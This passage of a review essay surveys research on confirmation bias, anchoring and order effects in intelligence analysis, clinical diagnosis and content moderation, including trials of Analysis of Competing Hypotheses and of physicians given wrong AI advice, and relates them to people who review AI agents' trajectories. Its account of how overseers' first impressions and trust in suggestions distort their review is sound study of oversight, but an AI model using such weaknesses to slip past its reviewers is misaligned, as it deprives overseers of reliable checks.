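Tolcott and Cheikes also each asked the analysts for an explicit judgement before most of the evidence arrived. Some of the primacy effect in these studies may therefore come from people's own early answers, as in Park and colleagues' experiment. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same file and asking only one for interim estimates.

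Time pressure could lead an officer to rely on the latest signal because she can't reconsider the earlier ones, or to keep her first reading because she has no time to form another. In Perrin and colleagues' experiment, changing the officers' workload had only a minor effect on their judgements. The analyst studies had no comparable deadline, so comparing them with the Patriot studies can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

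Early reports can also dominate when people haven't committed in writing to one enemy plan. Buck-Gengler, Bourne and colleagues (2010), in *The Anchoring Heuristic in Intelligence Integration*, simulated military intelligence gathering and found prominent anchoring on early sources. They point out that this is especially harmful when the situation is changing, because the oldest reports are the most likely to be out of date. For example, an analyst may keep relying on the first sighting of a convoy that has since moved.

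The studies also differ in what they measure. Cheikes and colleagues had people rate each item, whereas an order effect can appear in the final verdict alone, which doesn't show whether people misread the evidence or gave it the wrong weight. The most informative experiment would give officers ambiguous items in different orders and record how they interpreted each one when it appeared.

### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

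Intelligence agencies have long recommended a remedy for such biases, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst who uses it rates every item of evidence against every hypothesis in a table and concentrates on what counts against each one. Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the CIA, set out the method in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It has eight steps:

1. List all the plausible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
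2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one.
3. Draw up a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and work along each row, asking how well that item fits each hypothesis.
4. Revise the hypotheses, and delete items that fit them all equally well.
5. Judge how likely each hypothesis is, by trying to disprove it rather than to prove it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items that might be wrong or deceptive.
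7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that seem less likely.
8. Name future observations that would suggest the conclusion is mistaken.

The bank's reviewer could fill in a small table about the café owner. Her colleagues might suggest a third hypothesis, that his sales are real but he hides some of them from the tax office.

| Evidence | Money laundering | Real sales, hidden from tax | Honest owner |
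|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits most evenings | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Four days without deposits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Coffee deliveries match the takings | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Tax return declares the cash income | Fits? | Does not fit | Fits |

Working along the rows forces her to ask whether an honest owner would also deposit cash in the evening, a question people tend to omit. The deposits and the quiet days fit every hypothesis, so she deletes them. That leaves only the deliveries and the tax return, and neither counts against an honest owner.

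The question mark shows a limit of the method. The reviewer who judges whether the tax return fits laundering already suspects the owner. If she thinks a careful launderer would also file a return, she writes "fits", and in the table her reinterpretation looks like a neutral observation.

Rating evidence only as "fits" or "does not fit" also discards information. Suppose the owner made three deposits just below the amount that triggers a report to the authorities. An honest owner might do that, so each deposit "fits" both laundering and honesty, and a reviewer in a hurry may delete all three. But if each deposit was three times as likely from a launderer as from an honest owner, and the deposits were independent, together they should multiply the odds of laundering by 27. A finer scale such as MITRE's reduces this problem.

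The table also has no natural place for the base rate. If only 1 per cent of accounts are used to launder money, that is some of the best evidence in the owner's favour, but analysts may never give it a row because it isn't an observation about him. Analysts also rate each row separately, so they can easily overlook that two rows depend on each other. The program's alert and a colleague's note repeating it would look like two independent pieces of evidence against the owner.

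### Trials of ACH

The earliest trial of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) was Robert Folker's 1999 master's thesis at the Joint Military Intelligence College, which tested the method with intelligence analysts. According to Cheikes and colleagues, ACH helped the analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to the other. Both problems had fewer than 20 items of evidence.

The Iowa study also tested ACH. Twelve volunteers completed a tutorial and filled in the table as they read the evidence. The other 12 filled one in only after they had finished reading. The correlation between belief and later ratings was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cheikes and colleagues then divided the volunteers by experience.

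| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Experience as an intelligence analyst | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| No such experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

The method appeared to greatly reduce the bias among people without experience. It had no measurable benefit for the professionals, whose correlation was slightly higher with it. The study is best known for this result, but it rests on very few people. The high figure of 0.77 comes from five volunteers, and the statistical test treated their repeated ratings as 45 separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers also hadn't recruited people by experience, and they called the presence of so many analysts fortuitous.

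The volunteers who used ACH also rated each item of evidence as they read it, while the others rated the evidence after all four rounds, when they had settled on a conclusion. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign that this delay affected the professionals' ratings, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of ACH among the inexperienced volunteers. Rating the evidence promptly, rather than using the ACH table, might therefore have helped the inexperienced volunteers.

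ACH did have one effect on misreading. After the first round, volunteers without it misread neutral items 78 times, and in 61 of those cases they saw the item as support. Those who used ACH misread neutral items slightly more often, 101 times, but saw them as support in only 53 cases. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006), a report on ACH software, cites the study as evidence that users of ACH distorted evidence less. It would be more accurate to say that their mistakes were more evenly balanced.

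Pirolli's team at the Palo Alto Research Center built a program for ACH and a version that let groups share evidence and tables. Analysts in an unpublished government study found the single-user program easy to learn and were confident it would make their work more thorough. But people who used the program considered no more evidence and generated no more hypotheses than people who did ACH by hand. With the group version, teams whose members had different initial leanings showed less confirmation bias than teams of like-minded people. The mixed teams did no better than people working alone, though, and Pirolli suspects the effort of collaborating cancelled out the benefit.

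*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports a larger trial, which compared the accuracy of analysts recently trained in ACH with that of analysts from the same cohort without that training. Both groups judged probabilities whose correct values could be calculated. The ACH group was somewhat less accurate, and its probabilities were less coherent (coherent probabilities follow basic rules such as adding up to 100 per cent). However, it was better at judging which information was useful. Correcting the incoherence by formula and then averaging several analysts' judgements reduced the error by 61 per cent.

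*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the 50 analysts in that experiment had reasoned. Those trained in ACH didn't follow all its steps and were less likely to use the relevant base rates. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed. The two papers describe the same experiment, so they should count as one trial, not two independent failures.

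In a 2019 study, Martha Whitesmith gave people an intelligence scenario and found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effects of the order in which they saw the evidence.

The layout of the ACH table may also matter. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found that people were less likely to show confirmation bias when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of Heuer's arrangement. This suggests an easy improvement, but someone should repeat the experiment with analysts working on a long case before agencies redesign their forms.

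Together, the trials give little reason to expect that filling in an ACH table will protect an experienced overseer. They don't show that it does serious harm, although the loss of accuracy in Mandel and colleagues' experiment is a reason for caution. The psychologists Chang and Tetlock have also argued that such techniques could make analysts overcorrect, for example from overconfidence to underconfidence.

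### The case for ACH

Heuer and his later co-author Randolph Pherson also argue that structured techniques put an analyst's reasoning on paper, where colleagues can examine and criticise it. A supervisor can ask a reviewer why she wrote that a tax return "fits" laundering, but has no specific reasoning to question if she wrote only "suspicious". An experiment that measures only the analyst's own bias or accuracy would miss this benefit.

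A defender can also say that the trials tested only part of the method. The researchers gave the Iowa volunteers three hypotheses and all the evidence, so the volunteers could not benefit from generating alternatives. Their tutorial concentrated on the table and on contrary evidence. Heuer's last step, naming future observations that would overturn the conclusion, may be the most useful against lock-in, because the analyst commits to what would change her mind before she knows what she will see. The volunteers had no future observations to check, because their file ended after 60 items.

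These are fair objections, but they don't show that the full method works. If trained analysts skip steps even in an experiment, they will probably skip more at the end of a working day. How much criticism from colleagues helps also depends on how independent those colleagues are. Pirolli's like-minded teams could all see the table, but they still did worse than the mixed teams.

Software could reduce the labour. Pirolli's group version already used language processing and semantic search to help analysts handle evidence, and a current language model could fill in a whole table within minutes, which would make ACH practical for every flagged case. But if the model also supplied the ratings, the overseer would be checking another machine's judgement of the evidence, and she might accept a wrong "fits" as readily as she accepted the original flag. It would be safer for the model to propose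 alternative hypotheses and find relevant items, and for a person who hadn't seen the flag to rate those items.

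## Experiments and patient records in clinical diagnosis

A scan, an operation or the course of the illness often shows later whether a physician's first diagnosis was right. Hospitals also keep records of ordinary decisions, including those that ended well. Researchers can therefore study how an early label affects thousands of cases, instead of starting from a disaster as accident investigators do.

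Doctors have names for two ways an early diagnosis can persist too long. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* defines premature closure as stopping the diagnostic process before gathering or verifying all the information. Diagnostic momentum means that a diagnosis comes to seem more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives an example of how this can start. A doctor requests a scan and writes "probable Crohn's disease" (an inflammation of the bowel) on the form, and the radiologist attributes a mass in the bowel to Crohn's and discounts cancer. A surgeon who reads both the form and the radiologist's report may think that two doctors reached the diagnosis independently.

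A physician who closes a case too early isn't necessarily locked in. One more test result might change her mind, but she never orders the test, so a longer review would help her.

Diagnostic momentum can build simply because doctors accept other people's labels. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, residents (doctors training in a specialty) judged eight cases with suggested diagnoses, four right and four wrong. The residents tended to accept the suggestions, whether the right or the wrong ones came first. This doesn't prove blind trust, since residents who missed the early errors had no reason to become more careful.

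### How physicians read neutral findings

Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, tested whether physicians interpret neutral findings as support for the diagnosis they already favour. They gave 102 physicians three cases. Each opened with information favouring one of two competing diagnoses, such as heart failure and chronic lung disease in a patient who was short of breath. The physicians then read findings that favoured neither diagnosis, rated each on a scale running from one diagnosis to the other, and updated their belief. A control group of 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order and outside any case, so they had no leading diagnosis to influence their ratings.

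The physicians who had a leading diagnosis tended to rate the neutral findings as support for it, and this distortion grew with their confidence. On the 21-point scale, the average distortion was 1.78 points among less experienced physicians and 1.04 among those with more than ten years in practice. These averages are between a tenth and a fifth of the distance from neutral to the end of the scale.

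Here, professionals reinterpreted evidence in their own field, and this was recorded as each finding arrived. The volunteers who studied the USS Iowa explosion seldom misread evidence, but their scale had only five steps, so many would have rounded a shift this small to zero.

In the third case, the physicians finally saw findings that opposed the initial diagnosis. Of those who had followed the opening information, 56 per cent stayed with it, and those who had distorted the evidence more were more likely to stay. Staying was not clearly a mistake, because the opposing findings were the same ones that had led other physicians towards the opposite diagnosis at the start. Someone who weighed everything correctly would have ended roughly undecided. When the team later repeated the test with new groups of family physicians, only about a third still favoured the opening diagnosis at the end, and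 just over half had switched. Distortion was common in these experiments, but most physicians could still change their minds when they saw strong contrary evidence.

A physician can distort a neutral finding by exaggerating how well it fits the diagnosis she favours or by understating how well it fits the rival. Suppose she favours heart failure over lung disease, and 40 per cent of patients with either disease have swollen ankles. If she estimates that figure correctly for heart failure but puts it at only 30 per cent for lung disease, she gives the swelling a likelihood ratio of 1.33 in favour of heart failure instead of 1.

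Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, report that three research teams, including their own, had measured separately how much people played down the rival and how much they exaggerated the fit with the favourite. All three found that people played down the rival. The other two teams also reliably found that people exaggerated the fit with the favourite, but Nurek and Kostopoulou's study of physicians did not. This supports Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom's suggestion that much apparent confirmation bias comes from neglecting the alternative.

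Nurek and Kostopoulou had 50 family physicians think aloud while rating findings against two competing diagnoses. Half used one scale running between the diagnoses, and half used a separate scale for each. The two groups were equally likely to speak favorably of their leading diagnosis, but they differed in how much they disparaged the rival. A form with a separate scale for each explanation may therefore change the bias it is meant to measure.

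### What psychiatrists looked for after a first diagnosis

Whereas Kostopoulou and her co-authors chose which findings the physicians saw, Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues let their participants choose in *Confirmation bias: why psychiatrists stick to wrong preliminary diagnoses* (2011). Mendel's team described a 65-year-old man who had apparently overdosed on sleeping pills and was often close to tears, and asked 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students whether he had Alzheimer's disease or severe depression. The case was meant to suggest depression, the wrong diagnosis, and 97 per cent of the psychiatrists chose it.

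Participants then saw 12 short summaries, six pointing to each diagnosis, and could ask for the full text behind any of them. The summaries were balanced, but the full texts contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's and only weak evidence for depression. Mendel and colleagues called a search confirmatory if it included more items for the participant's first diagnosis than against it.

| What the psychiatrist asked to read | Psychiatrists | Wrong final diagnosis |
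|---|---|---|
| More items for the first diagnosis | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Equal numbers | 32 | 15 (47%) |
| More items against it | 33 | 9 (27%) |

The psychiatrists who searched for confirmation did worst, but they made up only 13 per cent of the group (compared with 25 per cent among the students) and made 7 of the 31 wrong final diagnoses. The other 24 psychiatrists who got it wrong had asked for at least as much material against their first diagnosis as for it, so one-sided searching can't explain most of the errors.

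Those 24 may have reinterpreted memory problems as a symptom of depression. They may also have recognised the evidence for Alzheimer's but given it too little weight, or known too little about dementia to see its importance. Mendel and colleagues didn't record how participants understood each text, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Premature closure probably contributed, since participants who read six items or fewer were less accurate.

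The study can't show that confirmatory searching caused the errors either. Mendel and colleagues didn't assign anyone a way of searching, and a psychiatrist who was already more confident that the patient had depression may have been more likely both to look for supporting evidence and to keep her diagnosis.

More information did help overall. At least 42 of the 73 psychiatrists who began with depression switched to Alzheimer's. But every summary was labeled with the diagnosis it supported, so they could easily find the contrary evidence. Real patients' symptoms, bank accounts and agents' trajectories don't come with such labels.

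The mistakes would have affected treatment. Ninety-three per cent of the psychiatrists who reached the right diagnosis recommended a drug for dementia, but none of those who settled on depression did.

Even physicians who gather their own information can neglect a dangerous alternative. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney gave 84 family physicians a case with some features that suggested a heart problem and others that suggested a muscle or bone problem. The heart problem could have killed the patient, but 47 physicians diagnosed only the muscle or bone problem.

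### When the last piece of information counts most

Physicians can give more weight to what they read last than to what they read first, as Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996) found in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*. Family physicians read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a brief neurological disturbance and a normal brain scan, and estimated the chances of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack (a short interruption of the brain's blood supply). They thought the ischaemic attack less likely when the history of cancer came at the end of the case than when it came at the beginning.

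The recency effect appeared among both more and less experienced physicians. It also appeared whether they gave one estimate at the end or a new one after each item. Asking for early answers didn't produce a primacy effect here, though it may have contributed to the one among the intelligence analysts. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model correctly predicted recency for the step-by-step estimates but wrongly predicted primacy for the single estimate.

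An earlier experiment by Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, in *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease*, had a similar result. Physicians who received the patient's medical history first considered it much less important than those who received it last.

Medical and nursing trainees have shown the reverse. In *Primacy Effects in Clinical Judgments of Contingency* (1988), they saw a series of cases and then judged whether a finding and a disease went together, and the early cases influenced them too much. The researchers attributed this to fading attention, which made the trainees misremember how often the later cases had shown the finding. A person whose attention fades hardly takes in the later evidence, so she neither reinterprets it nor knowingly discounts it. Fading attention also seems a real risk for anyone who reads a long agent trajectory.

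The physicians in the two recency experiments read a short case, and a history of lung cancer is hard to explain away, so the late information could outweigh the earlier information, as it sometimes did with the Patriot officers. These results are evidence against a general rule that the first impression prevails, but they are less informative about long and ambiguous reviews.

### Heart failure in the triage note

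*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) looked for the effect of a label in real emergency departments. It used records of 108,019 visits to US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, and came in short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs.

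Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse typed a short reason for the visit. This was usually something like "shortness of breath", but in 4.1 per cent of visits it also mentioned heart failure. A reviewer of AI outputs might receive a similar pre-screening note, with a short verdict from an earlier person or program. The table gives Ly and colleagues' results, adjusted for differences between the patients.

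| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Blood test used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Ly and colleagues isolated the effect of the note in several ways. Every patient had heart failure, so those whose note mentioned it didn't have a diagnosis that the others lacked. They compared visits to the same physician, so a few doctors who order many tests couldn't explain the difference. They adjusted for earlier clots, recent cancer or surgery, a fast pulse, low oxygen, and the duration and severity of the heart failure. They also excluded patients who were taking blood thinners, and those who had seen another doctor that day, because that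 appointment might have influenced the note.

The 30-day figure is their most useful check, because it shows that embolism was about equally common whether or not the nurse had mentioned heart failure. If nurses had mentioned heart failure only when it was causing the breathlessness, embolism should have been rarer among those patients, and physicians would have been right to test them less. The estimate is imprecise, and the true risk among those patients could have been lower by up to 0.23 percentage points, or about a fifth. Even that would be smaller than the drop in testing, which was a third.

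The check assumes that an embolism present at the visit keeps causing symptoms until someone finds it. But some clots may have formed after the visit, and physicians may never have found others.

Other influences could explain part of the result. A patient who thinks "it's my heart again" may say so to both the nurse and the physician, so the physician may be reacting to the patient rather than to the note. The nurse may know that the patient often comes in with worsening heart failure. The researchers' data lacked some signs that a physician would notice, such as swelling in both legs or coughing up blood. Randomly varying the wording of the note would separate its effect from these influences.

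The study is better evidence of a delay than of lock-in. Physicians eventually diagnosed embolism about as often in both groups, so a later test or doctor apparently corrected the first impression. The records also don't show anyone misreading a result. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* treats the two biases as separate mechanisms, but the records don't show what the physicians were thinking, so either bias could explain why they ordered fewer tests for embolism and more for heart failure.

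### Physicians who receive wrong advice from AI

Research on this problem began with software that reads medical images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

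Some earlier work in pathology tried to divide the labour between people and software. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 project by Wilder and colleagues on detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Wilder's team trained a model to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest, and to learn when to defer to them. This can reduce errors, but it gives a pathologist no guidance on what to do when she and the model disagree.

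Because language models can explain a wrong answer fluently, they brought the problem to diagnosis in general. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

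Physicians offered wrong advice in three of the six cases scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent in the group offered error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the wrong ones lowered scores by about 28 points per case. Consulting the model was voluntary, but about 70 per cent of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

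The advice was available from the start, so physicians could read it before forming their own view. The case already contained the information they could have used to correct themselves, and they received no new evidence afterwards. The results are therefore clearer evidence of automation bias than of lock-in.

In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians saw an AI's advice while evidence was still coming in. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, an AI assistant listened and displayed a changing list of likely diagnoses. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the list raised the share of consultations in which one of these was correct from 62 to 75 per cent.

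When physicians could see the AI assistant's main suggestion and it was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations. In the other consultations, the assistant ran in the background where physicians couldn't see it, and they made the same mistake as the assistant in 19 of 47. Much of the agreement would therefore have occurred even if physicians hadn't seen the suggestion. The remaining difference, 17 percentage points after adjustment, could be due to chance.

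The assistant also had no independent information about the patient, because it received only the physician's questions and the patient's answers. If a physician suspects heart disease and asks only about the heart, the assistant will receive mostly information about the heart and may well suggest heart disease. She could then take the suggestion as confirmation, even though her own questions helped produce it.

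Physicians could keep questioning the patient after a wrong suggestion appeared, but they couldn't order laboratory tests or scans. Cusacovich and colleagues compared only the final diagnoses with the assistant's suggestions, so their results don't show how often a physician adopted a wrong suggestion and later abandoned it.

Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see the opinion of a customised GPT-4 system either before or after writing down their own. Physicians scored 75 per cent without AI, 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they saw it second. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. Nobody had planted errors in the advice, but it still made some answers worse. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

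On those same decisions, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. Those who answered first may have been reluctant to change their answers, as Park and colleagues' experiment with discs would suggest. But the AI was also less independent when it went second, having read the physician's answer. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. It was sometimes influenced even when told to disregard the physician's answer. A language model's second opinion is therefore likely to be more independent if the prompt leaves out the first.

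Physicians can also neglect good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76 per cent with access to a language model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Those with access may have given its answers too little weight, but Everett and colleagues mention another explanation, that the physicians lacked skill in prompting it.

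All these language-model trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old. Newer models probably give wrong advice less often, so physicians may have fewer chances to learn that they need to check the advice. The trials also don't show whether lock-in occurs, because none of them followed wrong advice with a decisive test result to see whether physicians would change their minds.

### Bias or missing knowledge?

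Many diagnostic errors may have less to do with bias than with missing knowledge, as the medical-education researcher Geoffrey Norman has argued. A physician who doesn't know that a disease can cause a certain symptom will misjudge that symptom however open-minded she is. If missing knowledge is the main problem, warning her about confirmation bias will do little good, and learning more medicine would help her more.

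*Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* used software to look for signs of several biases while pathologists worked through cases. The software detected at least one of these biases in 51 per cent of the wrong diagnoses. It found confirmation bias in only 0.7 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for anchoring and 33 per cent for availability, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. Similar mental shortcuts appeared in 21 per cent of the correct diagnoses.

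Such figures depend heavily on how researchers define the bias. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* cites a registry study that found confirmation bias in 55.6 per cent of cases where patients were moved up to intensive care in 2020. Software that looks for a fixed pattern of actions can miss a biased interpretation, while people who judge a case afterwards are prone to hindsight bias, as Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) warn in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. Neither 0.7 nor 55.6 per cent is a safe estimate for other settings.

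The veterans' records also suggest that other causes of delayed diagnosis matter more than a mention of heart failure in the note. Even when the note didn't mention it, physicians in the emergency department diagnosed only about a fifth of the embolisms found within 30 days. Ly and colleagues think anchoring contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other factors. By their estimates, the mention of heart failure would account for about seven missed or delayed diagnoses in the emergency department among the some 4,400 visits where it appeared.

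*Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that experiments with debiasing procedures in other specialties failed to reduce diagnostic errors. We would expect this result if the errors came mainly from gaps in physicians' knowledge, but it would also occur if the biases were real and the procedures were too weak to change them.

The Spanish consultations offer some support for the knowledge explanation. The AI assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest, which suggests that physicians often needed a diagnosis they hadn't thought of. But Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty by how badly unassisted physicians did in the same study, so chance exaggerates the contrast. A useful suggestion can also remind a physician of something she already knows, in which case the problem was premature closure.

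Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues (2017) found in *The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers* that family physicians' first impressions were strongly associated with their later diagnoses and decisions. They recommend helping physicians when they first generate hypotheses, which would help both those who lack knowledge and those who have it but settle too soon.

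Missing knowledge can't fully explain these effects. In the 2012 experiment, physicians with a leading diagnosis read neutral findings differently from a control group of physicians. The same team later had 85 family physicians rate the findings twice, a month apart, once within a case and once in isolation. Each physician served as their own control, and the distortion was about as large as in the 2012 experiment. The order effects also suggest this, because physicians who received the same facts in different orders reached different conclusions.

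Knowledge probably limits bias. A physician who knows how common swollen ankles are in both heart failure and lung disease is less able to read the finding as support for the diagnosis she favours. This would fit the findings that physicians with more than ten years in practice showed less distortion and that experienced psychiatrists searched less one-sidedly. It would also explain why a reviewer who has never seen a normal database repair may misjudge a disabled logging tool in an agent's trajectory, even if she has no prior suspicion.

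## Evidence from content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts on a platform break its rules. They usually spend far less time on a case than a physician does, so a first suspicion has little time to harden during a single decision. But platforms also judge whole accounts, and a suspicion about an account can last for months and affect how moderators read its later posts.

### From a flag to an account's record

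A case begins when a user reports a post or when a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, marks it as a likely violation. Software often makes the decision alone. Drecksler (2026) writes in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review.

When a post reaches a moderator, she may see a score, a suggested rule or the account's past violations beside it. She then removes the post, leaves it up or escalates it to a specialist. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), the fastest professional moderator averaged 6.6 seconds per post and the slowest 45 seconds, which leaves little time for evidence to accumulate during a single review.

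In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes how penalties accumulate in an account's record. When Meta removes a post, it may give the account a strike, which expires after a year. More strikes bring tighter restrictions, and at a certain number Meta disables the account. When users report a whole account, Meta's reviewers look at its name, profile picture, strike history and a few recent posts.

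A moderator can reasonably use a user's earlier strikes to interpret an ambiguous remark, but this can lead to the double updating that Fryer and colleagues describe. If she removes an unclear post because of those strikes, the next moderator may count the new strike as independent evidence.

Suppose moderators remove 30 per cent of borderline posts when they can't see a user's record, but 60 per cent when they can see an earlier strike. If each removal adds a strike, ten borderline posts would bring the user about three strikes in the first case and six in the second. The extra three result only from moderators seeing the earlier strike. Because strikes expire, an old mistake eventually drops out of the record, unless it has already led to a ban.

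An account with a bad record can still escape close scrutiny. The account in the Oversight Board's case had numerous strikes, and Meta had restricted it ten times, yet Meta did not promptly review two posts that showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Staff found them only on the second of two internal reviews, after the journalist had complained through Meta employees she knew. The Board agreed with the permanent ban that followed.

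Evidence can also build up during appeals. According to *AppealMod* (2023), volunteer moderators on Reddit who considered an appeal first looked for signs of good behaviour in the user's history. If they found too little, they questioned the user. These moderators were looking for evidence against their earlier decision, evidence that a person with a strong confirmation bias would tend to neglect.

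### The father whose medical photographs Google flagged

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes a father in San Francisco, identified only as Mark, who noticed in February 2021 that his toddler had a painful swelling in the genital area. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. Mark's phone automatically copied the photographs to Google, where software that looks for previously unseen images of child abuse flagged them.

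According to the newspaper, a Google moderator would then have checked the photographs against the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took them. He lost his email, contacts, phone number and years of family photographs. He appealed and explained the infection, but within days Google refused to restore the account and gave no reason.

Google's reviewers had also gone through Mark's entire collection of photos of family and friends, according to the digital rights group EFF. They found a six-month-old video of a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman, and Google considered this problematic too. Mark didn't remember the video and could no longer watch it, but he thought he had probably filmed his wife and son on a happy morning at home.

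The San Francisco police obtained everything in the account, including messages, searches and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark but couldn't, because Google had shut off Mark's phone number and email address. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021 and appealed again, this time with the police report. Google still refused, and later told him it would permanently delete the account.

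When The New York Times asked about the case, Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. She also mentioned the video. Neither point is strong evidence against Mark. His son's symptom was swelling, so the lack of a rash was little indication of whether the photographs were medical, and a doctor had found them useful for a diagnosis.

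The first flag prompted the search that turned up the video, much as police in the facial-recognition cases used a match to decide whose photo to show a witness. A large family collection is likely to contain something that looks odd to a stranger. If one in every 10,000 innocent photos and videos looks suspicious out of context, a reviewer who searches 20,000 of them has an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. Even if every guilty person's collection contained such an item, finding one would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.16.

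Google kept to its decision after the police had examined the same material and cleared Mark. This looks like lock-in, but it may instead reflect the different questions that Google and the police were answering. The investigator asked whether Mark had committed a crime, whereas Google could decide that an image broke its rules whatever he had intended. The law professor Carissa Byrne Hessick suggested that Google might find it easier to refuse its services to people like Mark than to settle what is appropriate to photograph. It is also not public whether the person who handled the second appeal read the police report, or what they made of it.

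A later case shows how a company can refuse an appeal without believing the user is guilty. The NZ Herald republished a New York Times report about Jennifer Watkins, an Australian mother who lost her Google account after her seven-year-old son uploaded a video of his bottom on a dare. Google denied her repeated appeals. Its customer service agents told her the video broke the rules even if it was a child's oblivious act. Under that strict rule, evidence of innocence was irrelevant. A day after a reporter asked about the case, Google restored the account and acknowledged that nobody had uploaded the video maliciously.

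Google now says that people review all newly identified abuse material before the company acts on it. After a confirmed find, staff may examine the rest of the account, and Google may later apply additional detection to it. This makes sense if the find is correct, because an offender may well have more. But searching one account harder than others will also turn up more innocent items that look suspicious, and reviewers need to allow for this when they judge those items.

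Human reviewers reject some flags of this kind. EFF cites LinkedIn figures on 75 accounts reported to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 because their files matched known abuse material. When people checked the files, they confirmed only 31.

### How a suggested label changes a judgement

The best recent experiment tested people who report posts rather than professional moderators. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave 450 people in Germany a simulated feed of twelve posts, two of them illegal. Participants had to choose the legal provision that each illegal post violated. One group worked without AI, a second saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. The AI help was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

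| AI help shown | Correct when the help was right | Correct when the help was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

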